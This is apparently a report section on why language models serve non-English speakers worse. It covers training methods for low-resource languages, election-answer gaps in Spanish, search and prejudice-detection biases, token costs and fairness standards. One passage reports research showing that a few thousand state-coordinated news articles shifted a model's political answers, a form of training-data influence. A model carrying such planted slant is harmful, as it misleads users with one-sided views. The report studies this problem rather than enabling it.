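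Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation*, tested whether training on translated text first can help a model learn from a small amount of native text. They trained models on native text, on translations from English, or on translations followed by native text. The table shows the percentage accuracy of their largest models, which have 774 million parameters.

| Training text | Indonesian: sentiment | Indonesian: inference | Indonesian: toxicity | Tamil: sentiment | Tamil: inference |
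|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native | 63.7 | 56.6 | 54.7 | 86.2 | 43.4 |
| Translated | 62.6 | 61.6 | 45.2 | 90.6 | 43.6 |
| Translated, then native | 63.7 | 61.4 | 48.3 | 92.1 | 45.6 |

The native models had 4.3 billion tokens of Indonesian or 5 billion of Tamil. The models in the last row had 1 billion and 2.5 billion native tokens, yet did at least as well on everything except toxicity. Recognising an insult depends on culture, and models seem to learn little about it from translated text. The Tamil result is surprising because the translation system was very poor, with a BLEU score of 4.6 out of 100.

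Two features of the experiment may favour translation. Before the tests, Velasco and Roque trained every model on translated examples of each task, which resemble what the models trained on translated text had already seen. They also did not compare translation with repeating the native text, which costs much less.

According to *TransBERT* (2026), a 2023 study found that a model trained only on Basque text translated from Spanish was competitive with one trained on native Basque but no better, while adding translations to the native text did help. *Multilingual Language Model Pretraining using Machine-translated Data* (2025) reports new best results in Swahili, Welsh and other languages after adding a small amount of translated text to the training data.

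### What translation leaves behind

Translated text differs from native text even when it is correct. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Kunz (2026) trained small English models on text machine-translated into English from 24 languages to measure how this difference affects them. English has good tests, but translation into English is easier than translation into small languages, so the damage is probably greater in those languages.

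No translated corpus matched native English in perplexity. With a gigabyte of text, the model trained on native English had a perplexity of 11.8 on news, compared with 13.3 for the best models trained on translations. The gap was wider on web pages (15.3 against 21.0), but the native model had the advantage of training on the same kind of pages. On grammar tests, the native model scored 75.4%. The models trained on a full gigabyte of translations scored between 70.9% (from Arabic) and 74.4% (from Swedish), and generally did better when the source language was grammatically closer to English.

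The translations also kept traces of their source language. A model trained on translations from one language was better at predicting translations from similar languages. Text translated from English into Portuguese or Fijian would probably carry English patterns, which could reinforce the preference for English phrasing that Nakai and colleagues found.

Velasco and Roque had a language model simplify English text before it was translated, hoping to reduce translation errors. Models trained on these translations were worse at predicting native text than models trained on translations of the original English, probably because simplified English has less varied words and sentences.

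Even "native" corpora contain translations. Kunz cites a 2024 study by Thompson and others, which found that machine-translated text makes up a large share of the web, especially in languages with few resources. Comparisons between translated text and native web text may therefore understate how much worse translated text is. Idahl and colleagues warn that their corpus could add to the problem if future crawls collect it and developers train new translation systems on it.

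### Generated text

A language model can also write new text directly in the target language. *BhashaKritika* (2025) describes 540 billion tokens of such text in Indian languages, generated from prompts designed to add local context. Automatic filters check that the text is in the right language, reads fluently and isn't biased.

Generating training text with a model requires one that already writes the language well, and filters that work in that language. Both are missing for languages like Fijian. Local context is also hard to get right. Ranathunga describes an AI-written maths problem in which someone travels from Britain to Sri Lanka with Ceylon tea as a gift. Ceylon is the old name of Sri Lanka, so the traveller is taking the tea back to the country it came from. A filter for grammar or arithmetic would not catch this mistake.

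### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining is the usual way to use a small corpus. The model has already learned facts and patterns from other languages, so it mainly has to learn how the target language expresses them. Developers usually keep the old tokenizer, so a high token premium remains.

Longpre and colleagues estimated how long this head start lasts. For each of eight languages, they trained one model with 2 billion parameters from scratch and adapted a multilingual model of the same size. The adapted model was better at first, but the model trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language.

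Few languages have that much text. HPLT 3.0 has 658 billion tokens of Spanish and 584 billion of French, but 126 billion of Czech and 81 billion of Ukrainian. A model would need 45 passes through Basque's 3.2 billion tokens to reach even the lower figure. The counts come from different tokenizers, but the gap is too large for that to matter.

Larger models raise the threshold. Longpre and colleagues estimate that the compute $C$ at which the two methods are equal grows with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{1.65}$. Compute is about $6ND$, where $D$ is the number of training tokens, so

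$$D = \frac{C}{6N} \propto N^{0.65}$$

A model four times as large would need about 2.5 times as many tokens before training from scratch worked better than starting from a multilingual model. The exact threshold also depends on the multilingual model, and only one training mixture was tested for that model.

### What to mix with a small corpus

*AfriqueLLM* shows how much the rest of the training mixture matters. Yu and colleagues collected text in 20 African languages from FineWeb2 and two other corpora, and repeated the smaller languages up to four times. They added about a billion tokens each of English, French, Portuguese and Arabic. This mixture had 22.8 billion tokens. They then tried adding:

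- about 2 billion tokens of computer code and maths
- 324 million tokens that GPT-4.1 had translated from English, including worked maths problems
- 456 million tokens of parallel sentences

The table shows the results for Gemma 3 12B in the African languages. The translation column gives an automatic quality score, and the other columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | Translation | Maths | Exam questions | Inference |
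|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 52.5 | 24.1 | 48.2 | 39.8 |
| Text in 24 languages | 65.8 | 23.8 | 46.7 | 45.2 |
| + code, maths, parallel | 65.9 | 27.8 | 48.5 | 42.5 |
| + code, maths, translated | 66.2 | 30.9 | 48.5 | 44.6 |
| + code, maths, translated, parallel | 65.8 | 29.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 |

Ordinary text produced nearly all the gain in translation but did not improve maths. Yu and colleagues chose the mixture with code, maths and translated text for their final models. They suggest that larger models are more sensitive to the noise in parallel text.

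The benefit of the translated text is less clear than their summary implies. They tested the 4B model, but not the 12B model, with code and maths alone. For the 4B model, adding translated text to code and maths changed every score by less than one point. The 12B model's higher maths score may also come from the translated maths problems in particular.

Small corpora were enough for large gains. Oromo had only 93 million tokens of native text, a little more than Fijian has in the *ATLAS* mixture, but its average score with Gemma 3 12B rose from 41.4 to 54.5. The score for Swahili, which Gemma already handled well, fell from 66.8 to 66.3.

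### Loss of earlier abilities

Continued pretraining can damage a model's existing abilities, because training on the new text does not reward keeping them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The usual protection is to mix in text similar to the original training data. *AfriqueLLM* used English, French, Portuguese and Arabic text for this purpose, and it made up about a sixth of the final mixture. The table shows average scores before and after training.

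| Base model | African languages | English | French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 68.1 → 60.6 | 55.0 → 49.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 → 47.9 | 59.1 → 56.6 | 49.6 → 45.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 76.9 → 71.2 | 66.5 → 64.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 78.1 → 78.7 | 73.9 → 71.0 |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 83.4 → 79.9 | 76.7 → 74.1 |

Most models still lost several points in English and French. Yu and colleagues did not train a version without the English and French text, so the results don't show how much larger the loss would have been. The evidence for mixing is stronger for maths and exam knowledge, because the 12B model's scores on both fell with ordinary text alone and recovered with the additions.

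A higher learning rate changes the model more at each training step, so it learns the new language faster but loses more of what it learned before. Yu and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.0002 and found the best balance at 0.00005.

The Qwen3 models gained the most, although they started with the weakest results on African languages. Yu and colleagues conclude that a base model's general ability matters more than its knowledge of the target languages. But that knowledge still seems to help. After the same training, Qwen3.5 4B scored 57.1, while Qwen3 4B, which officially supports fewer languages, scored 54.9.

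### One broad model or several regional ones

A developer can try to serve all languages with one model or build separate models for groups of related or neighbouring languages. In *The Multilingual Scaling Myth*, an article from the African AI company Lelapa AI, Shikwambane (2026) argues for separate models and reports that models built for related languages are often better at telling those languages apart, but gives no figures. *MzansiText and MzansiLM* (2026) takes the regional approach, with a corpus and a model trained from scratch for South Africa's eleven official written languages.

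Oepen and colleagues trained 57 models on one language each and compared them with Google's multilingual mT5. On grammar tests, the single-language models averaged 93.5%, against 86.8% for the base version of mT5 and 91.4% for its much larger version. The single-language models also had newer and probably cleaner training text, so training on one language may not be the main reason they scored higher.

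*AfriqueLLM* supports combining the two approaches. The adapted Qwen3 14B averaged 63.6 in the 20 African languages, while the unadapted Gemma 3 27B, which has almost twice as many parameters, averaged 60.7. But much of the adapted model's ability came from the broad model it started from.

When Yu and colleagues expanded the regional group used to train Qwen3.5 4B from 20 to 50 African languages, the average score for the original 20 stayed at 58.3. The average for five of the added languages (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof) rose from 32.0 to 48.6.

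Training on related languages helped much less than training on a language's own text. Before the expansion, training on 20 African languages had not improved performance in these five at all, although Lingala and Luganda are related to Swahili and Kinyarwanda, which were among the 20. The adapted Qwen3 models did gain 2.7 to 4.4 points in African languages outside their training text, but the five languages gained 16.6 points from their own text.

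## What unequal quality costs speakers and what fairness would require

People who use chatbots in a language other than English may get less complete answers, pay more for the same content, or avoid chatbots altogether. Most studies of these problems cover languages with plenty of text, such as Spanish and Chinese, so little is known about how severely they affect speakers of languages like Fijian. No single standard of fairness settles how developers should divide quality between languages, because a change that helps the worst-served speakers can lower the average quality across all users.

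### Incomplete answers for Spanish-speaking voters

In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested how well six chatbots answer voters' questions in English and Spanish. The researchers work for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. For each of ten US states, they wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether a person can vote by mail there. In June 2026, they put every question to every chatbot once in each language, with web search on, and compared the 1,800 answers with official rules. They counted a correct answer as incomplete if it left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline.

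Overall, 71% of the English answers and 55% of the Spanish ones were accurate and complete. The table shows the percentages for each model. The Spanish figures for Gemini, Grok and Claude are derived from the drops that de la Fuente and colleagues describe.

| Model | English | Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84 | 60–64 |
| Grok 4.3 | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64 | 50 |
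| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Incomplete answers accounted for almost two thirds of the overall drop. The share of outdated or wrong answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. On the question about voting by mail, 77% of the English answers were complete, compared with 42% of the Spanish ones. Some Spanish answers translated terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices.

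Spanish has more text online than almost any other language, and current Claude models score at least 98% as well in Spanish as in English on translated exams. But these exams use multiple-choice questions with four options, so they don't test whether a model gives a voter every relevant deadline and exception. The chatbots may also have searched the web less often in Spanish. On a separate set of questions containing misleading claims, about 3% of English answers and one in six Spanish answers had no linked sources. The chatbots still rejected the misleading claims almost as often in Spanish (89%) as in English (91%).

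The overall gap is too large to be chance, but GPT-5.5's seven-point drop could be, since it answered only 150 ordinary questions in each language. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states partly because the rules there had recently changed or were in dispute, so chatbots may do better in other states.

An earlier test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, found larger problems in other languages (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025, *AI Misinformation Monitor*). Ten leading chatbots failed on more than half of the Russian and Chinese questions about the news. NewsGuard counted both false claims and non-answers as failures, so the failure rate doesn't show how often the chatbots gave false information.

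### When a government shapes the training text

Even a language with plenty of text can give a model a one-sided view. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues traced how Chinese state media affect what models write. They first searched CulturaX, an open training corpus, for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found it in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%.

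Excluding official websites would leave most of this material in place. According to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, only about 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites.

Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2 further on state-coordinated Chinese news articles. After training on as few as 6,400 of them, the model gave answers to Chinese questions about Chinese politics that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Training on other Chinese news had a smaller effect, so the change did not come only from seeing more Chinese text.

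Commercial chatbots showed a similar pattern. Nine people compared answers to the same political questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. On questions not about China, the result was no different from chance. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments with tight media control more favourably in the national language than in English. This result is a correlation, and companies keep their commercial models' training data secret, so state media may not explain the whole difference.

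The study did not test low-resource languages, but they may be easier to influence. Most languages in FineWeb2 have fewer than 10,000 documents, so 6,400 new documents would be a large part of the available text in any one of them.

### Search that favours widely used languages

Chatbots can look up facts missing from their training data, but the language of a document affects whether they find and use it. In *Faux Polyglot*, Sharma, Murray and Xiao (2025) tested this by inventing a festival and a war, so that models could not answer from memory. They created 170 documents in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic, some of which contradicted one another.

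The tested search systems find documents whose vectors are similar to the question's. On average, 68% of the ten highest-ranked documents were in the question's language. With equal numbers of documents in five languages, a system that ignored language would average about 20%.

Sharma and colleagues also gave six language models pairs of documents in different languages and checked which one each answer drew on. When one document was in the question's language, 42% of answers drew on that document and 30% on the other. Another 9% used both, and the rest matched neither.

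When neither document was in the language of the question, the models used English documents most often (49%), followed by German (44%), Chinese (42%), Hindi (41%) and Arabic (40%). Fijian speakers would often be in this situation because so few web pages are in Fijian. If two countries gave conflicting accounts of a dispute, one in German and one in English, the models would tend to give a German speaker the German account and a Fijian speaker the English one.

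The preference for English is clearer than the order of the other languages, whose scores are close together. Software translated the documents from English, and translation errors may have made some of them harder to use. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment included no very low-resource languages.

### Uneven detection of prejudice

Chatbots can also be worse at recognising prejudice in languages other than English. In March 2026, the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested four chatbots in English and Persian. *Lost in Translation* reports that all four were less likely to name and reject antisemitism in Persian. One question asked whether American behaviour towards Iran had been "Jewlike". Gemini called the word antisemitic in English but mostly discussed geopolitics in Persian.

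The word is a common insult in Persian, and ADL suggests that it often appears without objection in the Persian text in models' training data. Adding more text of the same kind would not solve this problem.

The ADL study gives no failure rates, so the size of the difference between the English and Persian answers is unknown. It reports 800 responses, but eight questions asked ten times of four chatbots in two languages would give 640. The analysts read the Persian answers in machine translation, which could have changed their tone, and a native speaker checked only 20 responses. The facts missing from the Persian answers are easier to verify. ChatGPT provided nearly 300 links in English and none in Persian, and some of Gemini's Persian answers treated the war that had begun in February as hypothetical.

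*Mind the Gap* (Hira, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) tested models for stereotypes in English, Dutch, Spanish and Turkish. It found that their results were consistently worse outside English, and that methods for reducing bias in English did not reliably work in the other languages. The industry group Frontier Model Forum reports in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that safety training in general transfers unevenly between languages, and that developers rarely do it in languages other than English.

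### Higher prices and lower adoption

Most providers charge by the token, so a language with a high token premium costs more to use. Businesses and public services that build on a paid model bear this cost first and may pass it on to their users. People who use a free chatbot do not pay it directly.

Price seems to affect which chatbots people use. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) estimates that use of DeepSeek, which offers a free chatbot, is two to four times higher in Africa than in other regions. But Huawei also promoted DeepSeek there, and the estimate does not show how many people are kept from using AI by token premiums.

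Poor quality may also discourage people from using AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft data to compare AI use in 147 countries and territories. In countries whose main language is low-resource, 9.9% of working-age people used AI, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. The low-resource-language countries also tend to be poorer and have less internet access. After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, the researchers estimated that language accounted for 2.1 percentage points of the difference.

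| | AI users (%) |
|---|---|
| Actual share in countries with a low-resource language | 10.0 |
| Estimated share if language were no barrier | 12.1 |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 10.4–13.8 |

Language therefore seems to matter, but it explains less than a fifth of the raw gap. The evidence is also fairly weak, because Misra and colleagues calculated the effect in four ways and two of the intervals just include zero.

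They also classify each country by one main language. Fiji and Kenya count as high-resource, presumably because English is an official language in both, although many people there mainly speak other languages. Indonesia counts as low-resource, even though the same paper lists Indonesian as a mid-resource language. Such errors would often make a real effect look smaller, but they could also make it look larger.

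AI use in South Korea rose as models improved in Korean. The share of people using AI there grew from 25.9% to 30.7% between the first and second halves of 2025, the largest increase Microsoft measured. On a Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. But the government was also promoting AI during the same period, and a feature for making pictures in the style of a Japanese animation studio had become hugely popular. Microsoft did not separate the effects of these two factors from the effect of better models.

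Adoption figures also don't account for people who switch to English. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a study of Italian users, found that 56.5% of graduates used English with chatbots, compared with 38.2% of non-graduates. Users considered English queries more reliable. In *RealityTest* (2026), most participants whose main language was Hindi said they used AI in English. Switching avoids some of the disadvantages of lower-quality output, but only for people who know English well enough.

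Habit and design may also influence which language people use with a chatbot. *Beyond Bilingual* (2026) found that students in Curaçao and Aruba, most of whom speak three or four languages, mainly used English with a chatbot. But the chatbot had greeted them in English, so their choice may not show which language they preferred.

### Five standards of fairness

Developers who want to reduce these costs need to decide what they are aiming for. Five possible standards are:

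- **Equal cost:** The same content costs the same in every language.
- **Equal accuracy:** The gap between languages is as small as possible.
- **Best result for the worst-served:** The lowest score of any language is as high as possible.
- **Greatest total benefit:** The average score is as high as possible, with each language weighted by its number of speakers.
- **Minimum level:** Every language reaches a score that is good enough for the task.

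To see how they conflict, suppose that 90% of a model's users speak one language and 10% speak another. The developer can train a model that scores 90 in the larger language and 50 in the smaller one, or a model that scores 80 and 60.

| Standard | 90 and 50 | 80 and 60 | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy (gap) | 40 | 20 | 80 and 60 |
| Worst-served language | 50 | 60 | 80 and 60 |
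| Average weighted by speakers | 86 | 78 | 90 and 50 |
| Minimum level of 55 | one language fails | both pass | 80 and 60 |

The weighted averages are 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 and 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 60 = 78. The more equal model halves the gap between the languages but lowers the average by eight points. With equal weights, both models would average 70. Equal cost is not a basis for choosing between them, because cost depends on tokens and prices rather than on these scores.

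### What each standard leaves out

Judging models by whether they are equally accurate across languages can favour a model that is worse for everyone. A model that scored 55 in two languages would have no gap, but speakers of both would be better off with a model that scored 80 in one and 60 in the other. In the election study, Grok's gap between English and Spanish was about half of Gemini's, but Gemini gave more accurate and complete answers in both languages.

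Focusing on the worst-served language avoids this problem but doesn't account for how many people benefit or how much others lose. Of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, the worst-served is probably one with almost no text, where even a large effort might achieve little. This standard works better when helping one language barely harms the others. Foroutan and colleagues used it to choose tokenizer merges, and overall compression hardly changed.

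Weighting scores by number of speakers accounts for both how many people are affected and how much they lose, but it can justify leaving a small group with a poor model. If a group makes up 10% of users, its score has to rise by more than nine times the larger language's loss before the average improves. In practice, the smaller language can gain more than the larger one loses. When Chung and colleagues replaced proportional sampling with UniMax, the Bengali score rose by 5.7 points and the English score fell by 1.0. If these were the only two languages, the weighted average would rise as long as Bengali speakers made up more than about 15% of the total.

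The result also depends on whom the developer counts. If poor quality keeps people from using a model, weighting by current users gives the least weight to the languages it already handles badly. Weighting by all speakers or using the representation ratio avoids this.

The minimum acceptable quality depends on the task. A few errors may not matter in a film recommendation, but a wrong deadline can keep someone from voting. If election answers had to be accurate and complete at least 80% of the time, only GPT-5.5 would have passed in both languages. A minimum standard does not help users choose between models that all pass or all fail, and it gives developers no reason to improve a model's quality in a language where it already passes.

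Equal cost is the easiest standard to check, but it does not guarantee good answers. A provider could meet it with a fairer tokenizer or by charging less per token in languages that need more tokens for the same content. With lower prices, the provider or other customers would pay for the extra computation. In Foroutan and colleagues' experiment, making token counts more equal hardly changed accuracy, so a speaker could pay an equal price for a much worse answer.

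Developers can combine standards, for example by bringing every language they advertise up to a minimum level and then maximising the weighted average. Under this rule, they would choose the model that scores 80 and 60 if the minimum were 55, but the one that scores 90 and 50 if it were 45. The minimum therefore affects which speakers get lower quality than the other model would have given them.

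These conflicts are greatest when the budget is fixed. A better model can raise quality in both languages at once, as newer Claude models have done in Yoruba and English.

### Bias in methods as well as data

In *Tackling Language Modelling Bias in Support of Linguistic Diversity*, Bella, Helm and colleagues (2024) argue that unequal quality comes from how researchers build language technology as well as from a lack of text. They measure a system's bias by the coefficient of variation of its scores across languages. A system that scores 90 in one language and 50 in another has a bias of 0.40, while one that scores 80 and 60 has a bias of 0.20.

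A weakness of the measure is that its result depends on whether one counts correct answers or errors. Suppose a developer halves the errors in both languages, so that scores of 90 and 50 become 95 and 75. The bias falls from 0.40 to 0.17 when measured by correct answers but stays at 0.94 when measured by errors, because speakers of the smaller language still get five times as many wrong answers.

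Bella and colleagues distinguish between bias that more data could remove and bias in a system's design. One of their examples is a group of multilingual dictionaries that link words through their English meanings. Swahili and Japanese have separate words for cooked and uncooked rice, but English uses "rice" for both. A dictionary that links Swahili to Japanese through English therefore loses the distinction, however many words it contains.

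Researchers tested what share of the links between words four lexical databases could represent in principle. One database, based on English, could represent 68% of the links for English but only 49–51% for Asian languages. The researchers chose 32 concepts from subjects in which languages differ a lot, such as family and food, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary vocabulary.

Translation software can make similar mistakes. Hungarian normally uses different words for older and younger brothers. When Bella and colleagues had software translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into Hungarian, it produced a sentence meaning "My *older* brother is three years younger than me". Newer systems may translate this sentence correctly, but a test that only counts matching words could still give such a mistranslation a high score.

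Researchers' working methods can hide these errors. Some researchers remove accents from text, although accents distinguish words in many languages. Others build tools for dozens of languages that nobody on the team can read, so they cannot notice when the text is poor or in the wrong language.

Bella and colleagues helped build an alternative, the Universal Knowledge Core, a database that records when a language has no word for a concept. By their measure, its structure has no bias on the same 32 concepts. But it still needs more data, because only 7% of its word lists contain more than 1,000 words, while those for major European languages contain over 50,000.

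### Consent and control

Many communities want a say in who collects text in their language and what happens to it. Bella and colleagues write that linguists such as Steven Bird criticize Western researchers for setting the goals and giving native speakers minor roles, such as labelling data. In LiveLanguage, the project that extends the Universal Knowledge Core, local communities set the goals and own the results. They can keep a word list for teaching children, for example, without adding it to the shared database.

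Bella and colleagues defend this as both just and more effective. Speakers are more likely to contribute to a project that meets their own needs, and they can spot errors that outsiders would miss.

The main objection is that withholding text may leave a language further behind. Misra and colleagues argue that no technical method can replace enough good training data. The gains in Oromo in *AfriqueLLM* suggest that even small amounts can help a great deal. If the owners of a Fijian collection of similar size kept it private, all Fijian speakers would lose the possible benefit, including those who had no part in the decision.

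A community can control its text without withholding it. It could allow some uses and refuse others, or share the text on condition that the developer tests the model with native speakers. This is easier for new recordings and scanned books than for web pages that developers have already copied.

Deciding who should give consent can also be hard. A local university or language centre might represent a few thousand speakers, but Swahili has about 80 million in several countries. Bella and colleagues therefore warn against treating all under-represented languages like small Indigenous ones. Swahili and Bengali have government and academic support, while Breton has few speakers but more funding than most small languages outside Europe.

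### Commitments on language quality

Some AI companies have made a voluntary promise to test their models in more languages. It is part of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, announced at a summit in India in February 2026. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, describe it as the first of its kind but not binding. According to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*, the participants include Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen as well as leading international companies.

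A promise to test is weaker than any of the five standards, because a company can keep it and still offer a model that does badly in most languages. The promise's value depends on which languages the company tests and whether it publishes a separate result for each. Most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages, according to the Frontier Model Forum.

Legal duties may be stricter in some cases. Laws on discrimination, consumer protection or public services could apply to a chatbot that serves some speakers badly, depending on the country, who offers the chatbot and what people use it for. For example, a public office that uses a chatbot to answer questions about benefits may have duties to speakers of minority languages that the model's developer does not have.
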